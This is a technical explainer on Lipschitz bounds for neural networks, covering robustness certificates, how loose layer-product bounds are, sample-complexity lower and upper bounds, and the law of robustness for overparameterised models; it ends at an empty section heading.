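# How Much Data Robust Learning Needs Under a Lipschitz Bound, and What It Means for Large Models

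## What does it mean to bound a model's Lipschitz constant?

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in the function's output and the change in input that causes it. In machine learning, it measures how much a trained model's output can change when its input changes slightly. Interest in it grew after 2013, when researchers began to publish adversarial examples, which are images that a classifier mislabels because of changes too small for a person to notice. A small Lipschitz constant can rule out such errors within a calculable distance of the original image.

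Several theorems show that learning under a Lipschitz bound, or learning to be robust by any method, can require many more training examples or a much larger model than ordinary learning. In the worst case, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of coordinates in each input.

### The constant and the certificate

A function f is Lipschitz if some number L satisfies

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

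for every pair of inputs x and x′. The smallest such L is its Lipschitz constant. The bars stand for a norm, a measure of length, which below is the ordinary Euclidean one unless the text names another. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, recall a theorem of Rademacher by which L is also the steepest slope of the function, that is, the largest norm its matrix of partial derivatives (the Jacobian) takes over all inputs. The function 3x has constant 3. The function x² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole line, because its slope grows without limit, but on the interval from −1 to 1 it has constant 2.

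The Lipschitz condition is harder to apply to a classifier, because its output is a label, which changes abruptly from one class to another. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* that no classifier can be Lipschitz in the strict sense unless it gives every input the same label. But the score function used to choose the label can be Lipschitz. A typical network computes one score for each class and returns the class with the largest score. The margin m is the difference between the largest score and the second largest.

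A certificate follows in a few lines. Let the input move by δ. The whole vector of scores then moves by at most L‖δ‖. Write a for the change in the leading score and b for the change in a rival's score. Both are coordinates of the same vector, so a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖². The lead shrinks by at most |a| + |b|, and under that constraint the sum is largest when the two changes are equal in size, where it comes to √2 · L‖δ‖. The label therefore cannot change as long as

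‖δ‖ < m / (√2 · L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved the result in this form.

Suppose a network with L = 3 gives an image the scores 4.0 for "cat", 2.5 for "dog" and 0.3 for "lorry". The margin is 1.5, and the certified distance is 1.5 / (1.414 × 3), or about 0.354. Changing the image by that distance can move the score vector by at most 1.06. In the worst case, this lowers "cat" by 0.75 and raises "dog" by 0.75, which ties them at 3.25.

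The factor √2 applies when L is a single constant for all the scores together, measured in the Euclidean norm. Brau and colleagues give the general version. If L refers to the norm that measures a change by its largest coordinate, the factor becomes 2. A two-class model with a single score, whose sign decides the label, needs no factor, and the certified distance is |f(x)|/L. Bounding the difference between each pair of scores directly, as *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) does, can give a better result, because the difference between two scores that tend to rise and fall together changes slowly. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) also derives √2 from this difference, by treating the margin as a function of the input with a Lipschitz constant of at most √2 · L.

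The certificate concerns stability only. If the network is wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

### The ratio of margin to constant

Multiplying every score in the example by ten gives scores of 40, 25 and 3, a margin of 15 and a Lipschitz constant of 30, but the labels and the certified distance of 0.354 stay the same. We therefore cannot infer anything about a classifier's robustness from a Lipschitz constant of 30 without also knowing how large its margins are.

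Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) show in *Pay attention to your loss* that a limit of 1 does not restrict which decision boundary a classifier can draw. Any ordinary network has some constant L, so dividing its scores by L gives a network with constant 1 that makes the same decisions and is equally resistant to attack. To demonstrate this, they trained a network with constant 1 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes, after replacing the labels with random ones. The network memorised the random labels, reaching 99.96% accuracy on the training set.

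The scale of the scores does affect the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, converts scores into probabilities and rewards confident correct answers, so scaling up the scores lowers the loss on correctly classified examples. Practitioners often multiply the scores by a factor (the inverse of the temperature) before computing the loss, which has the same effect on the loss as allowing a larger L. *LiST* (2026) uses this equivalence to calibrate networks, which means making their stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. The equivalence is exact when rescaling a trained network, but it does not hold between the results of separate training runs. In that paper's experiments, the best constant to impose during training was about 32, while the best factor to apply after training a network with constant 1 was only about 1.85. The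 paper attributes most of the mismatch to the much lower accuracy of the network with constant 1.

If nothing limits a network's Lipschitz constant L, training with cross-entropy keeps increasing it. Béthune and colleagues prove that L must go to infinity as the training loss goes to zero. In their experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data while validation accuracy stayed near 99%. The raw constant of an ordinary network therefore depends partly on how long it was trained.

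Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 photograph. A standard ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but changing the photograph by a distance of about 0.07 reduces that margin to zero, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be above 100. A network with constant 1 is certified robust up to a distance of about 0.24 on the same photograph, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

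In regression, a model has to predict specific numbers, so its outputs can't be freely rescaled. If two inputs are a distance s apart and have targets −1 and +1, a function that hits both targets must have L of at least 2/s. Most of the theorems on data and model size use this setting, with targets between −1 and 1 and squared error, so the size of L is meaningful by itself there. L also depends on the units of the input. Recording pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides L by 255 and multiplies every certified distance by 255.

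### Global, local and layer-product constants

The definition above covers all inputs and gives the global constant. A local constant covers only a region, such as a ball around one photograph, and can be much smaller. It also supports a certificate, as long as the certified distance stays inside the region. The slope at the photograph alone is not enough, because the function may be steeper nearby.

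Both constants are hard to compute. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the global constant exactly is NP-hard even for a network with two layers, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that for two other common norms even a rough approximation is hard, because efficient methods cannot avoid an error factor that grows almost in proportion to the input dimension.

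People usually compute the layer product instead. A network is a chain of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The Lipschitz constant of a chain is at most the product of the constants of its steps. ReLU has constant 1, and a matrix's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The product of the spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on L, and it takes very little computation.

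The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can also be useless as a bound. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training*, give a two-layer example in which y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y). The product is one million, but y is never negative, so z is always zero and the true constant is 0. In less contrived networks, the bound is loose because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the direction the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux calculate that, in an idealised network with random directions, each activation layer loosens the bound by a factor of about π, or roughly 100 over five linear layers.

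Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how loose their layer-based bound was on a small image network. It exceeded their estimate of the global constant by a factor of 39.9, while the global estimate exceeded the local one by a factor of only 1.13. They made these estimates by searching for steep slopes, and a search can miss the steepest, so the true looseness may be lower than 39.9. The gap is much larger for deep networks. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) used the layer product as an upper bound on the true constant and the steepest slope at any training example they checked as a lower bound. For ResNet50, a standard network for the ImageNet photographs, the two bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude.

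Khromov and Singh argue that the true constant is close to the lower bound, at least near real data. In a two-dimensional toy problem, where they could sample a million points across the whole input space, the lower bound was 136, the sampled constant 144 and the layer product 389. For the related ResNet18, they searched for steeper slopes by blending the thousand images with the steepest ones, and the slopes rose by less than a factor of two. This is good evidence about typical behaviour near the data, but a certificate still needs an upper bound, because an L that is too small gives a false distance, while one that is too large only gives a needlessly short one. Brau and colleagues warn that even the standard algorithm for spectral norms approaches its answer from below, so stopping it early overstates the certified distance.

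The slack in this bound depends on how the network was trained or built. Kuang and colleagues added the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants to the training loss and obtained an MNIST network with 98% accuracy whose Lipschitz constant provably lies between 5.5 and 6. Building each layer to have constant 1 also keeps this product from growing large.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language and multimodal models, are harder to bound because their attention layers multiply functions of the input by one another, much as x² multiplies x by itself. Brau and colleagues note that standard attention therefore has no finite global Lipschitz constant. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) modifies the architecture so that a bound exists. A language model with an enforced bound of 10 reached 21.2% accuracy, but the bound rose to 10²⁶⁴ when the model matched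 an ordinary baseline's accuracy. Dividing a margin by a number that large gives practically zero, even though the network's actual sensitivity may be modest.

### Counting examples, parameters and errors

One of the networks that Béthune and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 illustrates the first three terms. The sample size n is the number of training examples, here 50,000. The parameter count p is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, here about 400,000. The input dimension d is the number of coordinates in one input, here 3,072, because each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel.

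Training error is the average error on the n examples, and test error is the expected error on new examples from the same source. The noise level σ² is the part of the squared error that no function of the input can remove. Suppose the correct labels are +1 and −1 and an annotator flips one in ten at random. The best possible predictions are then 0.8 and −0.8, and σ² = 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. A model with a training error of 0.30 has fitted below the noise level by ε = 0.06. Chance fluctuations aside, it must have memorised some of the flipped labels. Its test error cannot be below 0.36, so the gap between the two errors is at least 0.06. Label noise is common in practice. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled.

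Robust error is the share of inputs that the model misclassifies under some perturbation within a radius ρ. If a model gets 4 of 100 test images wrong, and an attacker limited to ρ could make it misclassify 6 of the others, its ordinary error is 4% and its robust error is 10%. Certified robust accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no perturbation within ρ changes the answer. In this example it can be at most 90%, and it may be far lower if the bound on L is loose.

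Two numbers measure the size of a space. The packing number is the most points that fit at a given minimum distance from one another, and the covering number is the fewest balls of a given radius that cover the space. On the interval from 0 to 1, eleven points fit at spacing 0.1, and five balls of radius 0.1 cover the interval. In a ten-dimensional unit cube, with distance measured by the largest coordinate difference, these counts grow to 11¹⁰, about 26 billion, and 5¹⁰, about 10 million. Every exponential in the subject comes from this growth with dimension. A class of functions also has a covering number. For the L-Lipschitz functions, Wu and colleagues use an upper bound on this number, and the logarithm of the bound grows roughly as the number of balls needed to cover the input space. A larger L requires smaller balls, and therefore more of them.

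Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match random signs. We attach a random +1 or −1 to each training input, pick the function that agrees best with the signs, and average that agreement over many draws. The score is 1 for a class that can produce any pattern of signs, and about 0.08 on a hundred inputs for a class with only the constant functions +1 and −1. A Lipschitz bound L lowers the score when inputs lie close together, since a function with values between −1 and 1 can fully match opposite signs at two points a distance s apart only if L is at least 2/s. For a bounded loss, the test error exceeds the training error by at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses these functions produce, plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n.

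### Four costs that are easy to confuse

The letters n, p, d and L appear in results about quite different things. We can distinguish these results using a toy problem with ten input coordinates.

Learning an arbitrary Lipschitz function can require many examples. Wu and colleagues prove that every method that returns an L-Lipschitz function fails on some data distribution unless the number of examples is large. If L = 1, the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, and the squared error must be less than 0.25 above the noise level, the method needs at least ½ · 4¹⁰ = 524,288 examples. Extra parameters do not reduce this number, because they add no information about the function.

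Bounding the Lipschitz constant L also increases the number of parameters a model needs to fit noisy data. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) considers a model with p parameters whose error on n training examples in d dimensions is below the noise level by ε. It shows that L must be at least of order ε√(nd/p) for a broad family of models, on distributions where any Lipschitz function stays close to its average on almost all inputs. If ε is fixed, keeping L near 1 therefore requires at least on the order of nd parameters, or about 10,000 for a thousand examples in ten dimensions, constants aside. Fitting more examples requires more parameters. The law doesn't cover test error, so a model with enough parameters may still predict badly.

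Achieving low robust error takes more examples than achieving ordinary accuracy. Wu and colleagues restate a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues that the ratio between the two sample sizes is on the order of √d when the data come from two overlapping Gaussian clouds in d dimensions and an attacker can change every coordinate slightly. In ten dimensions, that is a factor of about three. This comparison doesn't involve a Lipschitz constant, and a model can have low robust error with an enormous global Lipschitz constant, as long as it is steep only far from the data.

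The constraint can also lower accuracy, a loss measured in percentage points with the data and architecture fixed. In principle, classification need not suffer this loss. Béthune and colleagues prove that when a positive distance separates the classes, some network with Lipschitz constant 1 makes no errors. Any loss in practice therefore has to come from finite data, the training procedure, or requiring margins wide enough to certify a useful distance.

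## How many examples does it take to learn an arbitrary Lipschitz function?

The count of 524,288 examples given above for a ten-dimensional problem comes from Theorem 4.3 of Wu and colleagues. The theorem covers inputs in a ball of radius 1, measured in any norm, and targets between −1 and 1 whose noise level σ² is above zero and at most ½. Take any learning method that always returns an L-Lipschitz function, and any ε between 0 and ½, where ε now stands for error above the noise level. Some data distribution then exists on which

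n < ½ · (2L / (1 − 2ε))ᵈ  implies  expected test error ≥ min(¼, ε) + σ².

The expectation is over random training sets of size n. At L = 1 and ε = ¼, each added coordinate multiplies the threshold by four. Wu and colleagues conclude that reaching a good test error can require exponentially many examples in d when L is fixed. This is correct for Lipschitz functions in general, but their hard example does not prove it because no L-Lipschitz function fits the example's labels, a problem that can be fixed by using smaller labels.

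### The packing proof

The proof starts by adding points to the d-dimensional unit ball, with no two closer than η, until no more fit. Every location in the ball is then within η of a chosen point, since otherwise there would be room for another. Balls of radius η around the chosen points therefore cover the unit ball. Each has a fraction ηᵈ of the unit ball's volume, so there must be at least (1/η)ᵈ of them. In ten dimensions with η = ¼, that is at least 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, points.

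Now suppose 2n of these points have equal probability, and an independent coin toss gives each one a label of +a or −a. A training set of n examples contains at most n different points, so at least half of the 2n points are missing from it. Because the tosses are independent, the labels in the training set give no information about the labels of the missing points.

To turn this into a bound, Wu and colleagues add label noise. Each time a point appears in the data, its label keeps the assigned sign with probability p, which is above ½, and has the opposite sign otherwise. The average label at the point is then ±(2p − 1)a, and the noise level is σ² = 4a²p(1 − p). Consider two assignments that differ only at one missing point v. Both produce the same training sets with the same probabilities, so the method returns the same prediction h at v in both cases. The squared distances from h to the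 two possible averages add up to

(h − (2p − 1)a)² + (h + (2p − 1)a)² = 2h² + 2(2p − 1)²a².

This sum is at least 2(2p − 1)²a², so the error at v averages at least (2p − 1)²a² = a² − σ² over the two assignments. At least half of the points are missing, so the test error, averaged over all assignments, exceeds the noise level by at least ½(a² − σ²). Some assignment must be at least as bad as the average, so with a = 1 and σ² at most ½, its excess is at least ¼. Learning theorists call this a no-free-lunch argument.

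The other half of the proof brings in the constant L. If two points less than η apart are labeled +1 and −1, with the same kind of noise, an L-Lipschitz function's predictions at those points differ by less than Lη. Its squared error is therefore at least 1 − Lη, which is no less than ½ − Lη + σ². Wu and colleagues set η = (½ − ε)/L, so that this last expression equals ε + σ². This choice also makes the packing count (1/η)ᵈ equal to (2L / (1 − 2ε))ᵈ, and half of that is the threshold in the theorem.

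### Why more data would not help on this example

With L = 1 and ε = ¼, the spacing η is also ¼. A 1-Lipschitz function can change by at most 0.25 over that distance, while the two labels differ by 2. If one label in ten flips, as in the annotator example above, the ideal predictions are 0.8 and −0.8. The best 1-Lipschitz function reaches only 0.125 and −0.125, so its squared error exceeds the noise level by (0.8 − 0.125)², or about 0.456. More training data cannot reduce this excess error, because it comes from the limit on L.

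The pair of points thus proves the theorem's conclusion for every n, so the condition on n is unnecessary. The formula suggests this too, since the threshold grows without limit as ε approaches ½ while the guaranteed excess error stays at ¼. At ε = 0.49, with L = 1 and d = 10, the threshold is 5 × 10¹⁹ examples.

The packed points have the same problem. When a packing has no room for another point, each point has a neighbour within 2η, which is 0.5 in this example. A 1-Lipschitz function can change by at most 0.5 over that distance, but fitting opposite labels requires a change of 1.6, even after the flips average out.

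Theorem 4.3 is therefore true, but its threshold is not the number of examples needed to learn an L-Lipschitz target. The error it guarantees has two causes, too little data and too small a Lipschitz constant, and only the first goes away as n grows.

### A hard example that a Lipschitz function can fit

Keep the points at least η apart, but shrink the labels to ±a with a = Lη/2. Two opposite labels now differ by Lη, so no pair of points requires a slope above L. Von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004), in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, show how to extend such labels from the points to the whole space without raising the constant. One of their formulas is

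f(x) = min over i of (yᵢ + L‖x − xᵢ‖).

Each term is an upward-opening cone with slope L and its tip at one labelled point, and f(x) is the height of the lowest cone at x. This function passes through every labelled point, so whatever labels the coin tosses produce, some L-Lipschitz function fits them exactly.

The no-free-lunch argument works for labels of any size. Leave out the noise, so that the whole test error is avoidable. With fewer examples than half the number of packed points, some pattern leaves an expected squared error of at least ½a², which is L²η²/8. Call this quantity α and solve for the spacing, which gives η = √(8α)/L. To guarantee an expected error below α on every L-Lipschitz target, a learning method therefore needs

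n ≥ ½ · (L / √(8α))ᵈ.

The table evaluates this for α = 0.01. The 3,072 coordinates in the last row are those of a CIFAR-10 image.

| Input dimension d | Examples needed, L = 1 | Examples needed, L = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 152,588 (about 1.5 × 10⁵) | 149 |
| 40 | about 4.3 × 10²¹ | about 3.9 × 10⁹ |
| 3,072 | about 3.6 × 10¹⁶⁸⁴ | about 6.1 × 10⁷⁵⁹ |

For L = 1, the packed points are 0.283 apart and the labels are ±0.141. Predicting zero everywhere, which requires no data, has a squared error of 0.02 on this example. In ten dimensions, halving that error therefore requires more than 150,000 examples.

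Unlike Theorem 4.3, this bound holds whatever function the method returns, even one with a very large Lipschitz constant. The argument assumes a Lipschitz condition only on the target, so the exponential count measures how many different targets are possible.

### How many examples are enough

A lower bound alone could be far too pessimistic or optimistic, so it helps to count the Lipschitz functions as well. If the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into ten equal pieces, a function with Lipschitz constant 1 can rise or fall by 0.1 on each piece. From the same starting value, this gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 zigzags, and any two differ by 0.2 at the end of the first piece where one rises and the other falls. In d dimensions, the corresponding construction has an upward or downward bump in each of about 10ᵈ small cells, which gives roughly 2 to the power 10ᵈ functions. A noiseless example reveals the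 direction of the bump only in its own cell.

Von Luxburg and Bousquet state the general result, which they take from work by Kolmogorov and Tihomirov. Write N(r) for the covering number of the input space at radius r, and D for the space's diameter. On a ball or a cube, the number of functions needed to approximate every function with constant 1 to within u, up to a vertical shift limited by D, lies between

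2^N(2u)  and  (2⌈2D/u⌉ + 1) · 2^N(u/2),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For functions with constant L, replace u by u/L, and let the allowed shift grow to LD. The logarithm of the count grows like (L/u)ᵈ on both sides, so the zigzag picture is accurate up to constants.

When there is no noise, a comparable number of examples is enough for a simple method that gives each new input the label of the nearest training example. If the unit ball is divided into N cells of diameter t, the prediction is off by at most Lt anywhere in a cell that contains a training example. The cells without one have a total probability of at most N/(en) on average, where n is the number of training examples and e ≈ 2.718, and the squared error there is at most 4. Choosing t = √(α/2)/L and n = 8N/(eα) therefore keeps the expected squared error below α.

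The number of cells can be as small as (1 + 4/t)ᵈ, so the sufficient n grows like Cᵈ(L/√α)ᵈ/α, where C is a constant. The value of C makes a large difference. For L = 1, α = 0.01 and d = 10, the argument guarantees that about 1.2 × 10²⁰ examples are enough, while the lower bound is 1.5 × 10⁵. Both bounds are exponential in d, and their bases depend on L and α in the same way, but the gap between them leaves the number of examples needed for a given problem very uncertain.

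The nearest-neighbour method is also closely related to Lipschitz learning. For two-class problems, von Luxburg and Bousquet prove that among the smoothest functions with the right sign and a margin of at least 1 on every training example, there is always one that gives the same labels as the nearest neighbour. An unrestricted search for the smoothest fit can therefore amount to looking up the closest training example, which explains why it needs examples near every part of the input space.

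Noise makes the problem harder because one label per cell is no longer reliable. Stone's *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* (1982) gives the best achievable rate for estimating a function with p derivatives from noisy data. In the Lipschitz case, p = 1, the squared error falls in proportion to n^(−2/(d+2)).

A calculation with cells shows where this exponent comes from. Average the labels in cells of width h. The function varies by about Lh within a cell, which contributes L²h² to the squared error. A cell contains about nhᵈ examples, so the noise that remains after averaging contributes σ²/(nhᵈ). Wide cells blur the function, while narrow cells contain too few labels. Making the two contributions equal gives

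n ≈ (L/√α)ᵈ · σ²/α,

leaving out constants, which may themselves grow exponentially with d. The factor (L/√α)ᵈ is the one from the hard example and the nearest-neighbour method. It counts the cells, and σ²/α is the number of labels needed to average out the noise in each.

Under Stone's rate, halving the squared error in d dimensions requires 2^((d+2)/2) times as many examples. The factor is 2.8 in one dimension, 64 in ten and about 2.1 million in forty.

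Bounds based on Rademacher complexity give a different exponent because they limit the gap between training and test error for every function in the class at once, including functions that no sensible method would choose. Von Luxburg and Bousquet find that, for functions with a fixed Lipschitz constant on a cube in d ≥ 3 dimensions, the complexity falls as n^(−1/d), and that this rate is exact up to constant factors.

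The argument compares the average values of a 1-Lipschitz function on two random samples of n points each. The largest possible difference between these averages equals the average distance between partners when the points in one sample are paired with those in the other to minimize the total distance. In a d-dimensional cube, partners are typically about n^(−1/d) apart. Reducing that distance to 0.1 in ten dimensions takes about 10¹⁰ points, ignoring constants, and halving it takes 1,024 times as many.

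### A smaller constant lowers the count

Under these formulas, a stricter Lipschitz bound reduces the number of examples needed. In the table above, reducing L from 1 to ½ divides the number of examples by 2ᵈ, which takes it from 152,588 to 149 in ten dimensions. The threshold in Theorem 4.3 also falls by the same factor, from 524,288 to 512 at ε = ¼.

A smaller L reduces the number of examples needed because it leaves fewer functions to choose between. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that the logarithm of the covering number for L-Lipschitz functions with values between −1 and 1 is at most a constant times ((1 + LD)/u)ᵈ. On a ball of diameter 2 in ten dimensions, lowering L from 10 to 1 reduces this bound by a factor of 7¹⁰, about 282 million. Wu and colleagues' Rademacher complexity bound falls in direct proportion to L when n and d are fixed, so a stricter bound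 on L makes the training error a more reliable guide to the test error, whatever the target.

More and colleagues also show that, within a Lipschitz class, requiring low robust error instead of low ordinary error adds little to these bounds. For squared loss, the robust loss at an input is the largest loss over all perturbations within the radius ρ, which depends on the function's highest and lowest values in that neighbourhood. These two values change no faster than the function itself as the neighbourhood moves, so each is an L-Lipschitz function of the input. The robust loss is the larger of the two corresponding ordinary losses, so its Rademacher complexity is at most twice that of the ordinary loss. By this measure, a method that can learn the class from n examples can also control its robust loss with a number of examples of the same order. The gap between robust and ordinary accuracy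 may still be larger for other models and other data.

If the target is steeper than L allows, no function in the class approximates it well, and the error levels off above the noise level, as it does for Wu and colleagues' closely spaced labels. Lowering L may therefore reduce the number of examples needed to get close to the best function in the class, but that function approximates the target less well. The data requirement is largest when nothing is known about the target except a loose upper bound on its slope.

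### The worst distribution and the actual one

All of these lower bounds have the form "for every method and every n, there exists a distribution", so the distribution can depend on both the method and the sample size. If n is 1,000, the hard distribution consists of 2,000 points. A training set of 20,000 examples drawn from it would include all of those points with probability about 0.9, and a method that stores labels would then make no errors. Proving the lower bound for n = 20,000 requires a new distribution with 40,000 points, which is possible as long as the ball has room for them at the required spacing.

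Stone's rate also concerns the worst case. His earlier paper, *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators* (1980), describes the rate as "uniform", meaning that it has to hold across the whole class of functions. A particular function in the class may be much easier to learn. A constant function, for instance, takes only enough examples to average out the noise, if the method is designed to look for one.

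The last row of the table is therefore not an estimate of how many photographs a network needs to learn CIFAR-10. Networks trained on its 50,000 images classify most new photographs correctly. This does not contradict the bound of 10¹⁶⁸⁴, which applies to a hard distribution whose inputs are spread through all 3,072 dimensions and whose labels are unrelated from one point to the next. Photographs occupy a small part of that space, so the dimension that matters may be much lower than 3,072. Their labels also follow patterns that extend well beyond each image's immediate neighbourhood.

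Assumptions about such patterns can remove the exponential growth. In Stone's general formula, the squared error falls like n^(−2p/(2p+d)) for functions with p derivatives. In forty dimensions with p = 20, the exponent is −½, so halving the squared error takes four times as many examples, compared with 2.1 million times as many for p = 1. Having twenty derivatives is a strong condition, and practical targets may not meet it.

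Restricting the form of the function can also reduce the data needed. Von Luxburg and Bousquet consider weighted sums of distances to chosen points, where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Every such function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and the complexity of this smaller class falls like 1/√n. Halving the complexity takes four times as much data in any dimension, compared with 1,024 times as much for the full Lipschitz class in ten dimensions.

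Linear functions are simpler still. Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2024), in *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees*, bound the Rademacher complexity of linear classifiers by uv/√n, where u limits the length of the input (with a constant coordinate of 1 attached for the offset) and v limits the length of the weight vector. For inputs in the unit ball and v = 1, the bound falls to 0.1 at 200 examples, whether d is 10 or 3,072. These classifiers are also 1-Lipschitz, but they need little data because a linear function has the same slope everywhere, so an example in one region gives information about all the others.

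The no-free-lunch argument applies to any procedure that turns examples into predictions, including a convolutional network or a transformer, so no method can beat the lower bound on every target. At a missing point whose label is +a or −a with no noise, predicting zero gives a squared error of a² in either case. Guessing +a or −a gives no error if the guess is right and 4a² if it is wrong. Averaged over all label patterns, guessing has an error of 2a², twice that of predicting zero, and it has the lower error only if more than three-quarters of the guesses are right. An architecture that favours certain patterns improves on the worst case when the target has those patterns, but can do worse than predicting zero when it does not.

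The same holds for pretraining, in which a network learns from a large general dataset before it sees the examples for a particular task. In these bounds, n is the number of examples of the target function only. Pretraining can greatly reduce the number needed if the earlier data are informative about the target, for example because both tasks depend on recognising the same objects. But if coin tosses decide the new task's labels, the earlier data contain no information about them, and the network needs as many examples as it would without pretraining.

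## How large must a model be to fit noisy data smoothly?

Fitting n examples usually takes about n adjustable parameters, just as solving n equations takes about n unknowns. Neural networks often have many more. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, by Bubeck and Sellke, partly explains why by showing that a smooth fit to noisy data takes about nd parameters, d times the usual number. In this section, ε is again the amount by which the training error falls below the noise level σ².

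### The law and its assumptions

The formal theorem concerns n independent examples with inputs in d dimensions and targets between −1 and 1. It makes four assumptions:

- The model has p real parameters, which stay within a region of diameter W. Moving them a distance s changes the output by at most Js at any input.
- The inputs come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry with a constant c, or from a mixture of k such distributions, where k is small compared with nε².
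- The noise level σ² is above zero.
- The dimension d is at least a constant times cL²σ²/ε².

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every function in the class with a training error of at most σ² − ε then has

L ≥ C · (ε/σ) · √( nd / (c · [p · log(1 + 60WJ/ε) + log(4/δ)]) ),

where C is a fixed constant. Leaving out constants and logarithms, L must be at least of order (ε/σ)√(nd/p). The fourth assumption is needed only for the σ in this formula. Without it, the theorem still holds with ε in place of ε/σ, which is the form quoted earlier.

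Training error cannot be negative, so ε is at most σ² and ε/σ is at most σ. In the annotator example above, σ² is 0.36. A model that fits every label exactly has ε/σ = 0.6, so it needs about 0.36nd parameters to keep L near 1. If the training error is only 0.06 below the noise level, ε/σ is 0.1 and the model needs about 0.01nd parameters.

Isoperimetry means that, for every bounded L-Lipschitz function f and every t ≥ 0,

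P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt² / (2cL²)).

In 1,000 dimensions with c = 1 and L = 1, at most 1.3% of inputs give a value more than 0.1 from the average. For example, the first coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere can be anywhere from −1 to 1, but its typical size is 1/√d, or about 0.03. Bubeck and Sellke list other distributions with this property, including suitably scaled Gaussians and the uniform distributions on a cube and on certain positively curved surfaces. For those surfaces, the law holds with the dimension of the surface in place of the number of coordinates.

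The limits on W and J are needed because a single real number can store unlimited information in its digits. Without them, one parameter could index a list of approximations to every Lipschitz function, and a model with p = 1 could fit anything. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network of this kind, with a Lipschitz constant of order d^1.5. For some value of its one parameter, the network matches the labels of at least three-quarters of the training points, even with 2ᵈ/100 randomly labeled points. In forty dimensions, that is 11 billion points and, ignoring constants, an L of about 250, far below the √(nd/p) of about 660,000. The theorem still holds because W is about 2 to the power 2ᵈ here, so its logarithm is enormous.

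The logarithm is modest for ordinary networks. In a network with D layers, J can grow exponentially with D, which weakens the bound to √(nd/(Dp)). If the product of the layers' spectral norms stays below some number B, a factor of log B replaces D. Even a product of 10⁴⁰ would lower the bound by a factor of less than ten. A parameter shared by several connections counts once. If only s parameters are nonzero, s replaces p up to a factor of log p, so compressing a large network into a small one does not avoid the law.

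### Why a smooth function rarely matches noise

The proof first bounds the probability that a single L-Lipschitz function, chosen before the data is drawn, fits random labels of +1 and −1 exactly. The function's average is at least 1 away from one of the two labels, say +1. By isoperimetry, the function equals +1 on at most a fraction 2 exp(−d/(2cL²)) of inputs. About half of the n examples have that label, and the function must match all of them, so the probability of an exact fit is at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants.

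With n = 1,000, d = 1,000, L = 5 and c = 1, the more exact expression gives a probability of about 10⁻⁴¹⁹². Guessing each label by coin toss would succeed with probability 10⁻³⁰¹. The smooth function does much worse because it takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs.

The probability that at least one of N such functions fits the data is at most N · exp(−nd/L²), by adding up the individual probabilities (a union bound). A fit is therefore unlikely unless log N is at least nd/L², which rearranges to L ≥ √(nd/log N).

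A network has infinitely many parameter settings, so the proof replaces them with a finite grid. The grid is fine enough that every function in the class is within ε/8 of a grid function with the same limit on L. Under the assumption on J, the number of grid functions N needed is at most (1 + 60WJ/ε)ᵖ, so log N is at most p log(1 + 60WJ/ε).

To handle partial fits, write each target as y = g(x) + z, where g is the best possible prediction and z is the noise. The training error of f is then

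average of z² + 2 · average of z(g − f) + average of (g − f)².

The first term is close to σ², the average of zg is close to zero, and the last term cannot be negative. A training error of σ² − ε therefore requires the average of z·f(x) to be about ε/2 or more. Bubeck and Sellke use ε/4 to allow for chance fluctuations.

We split f into its mean and its deviation. The mean contributes almost nothing, because it multiplies all the noise terms equally and these nearly cancel. The deviation is typically of order L√(c/d), and its product with the noise, averaged over n examples, is typically of order L√(c/(nd)). For one function, the probability that this averaged product reaches ε/8 is at most 2 exp(−ε²nd/(10⁴cL²)). A union bound over the grid then gives the law with ε in front, and a refinement that uses the size of the noise improves ε to ε/σ.

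The law restricts only a function's steepest slope. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit all the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. A network that memorises noise may therefore be nearly flat around most new inputs and steep only in small regions.

### A smooth fit with n(d + 1) parameters

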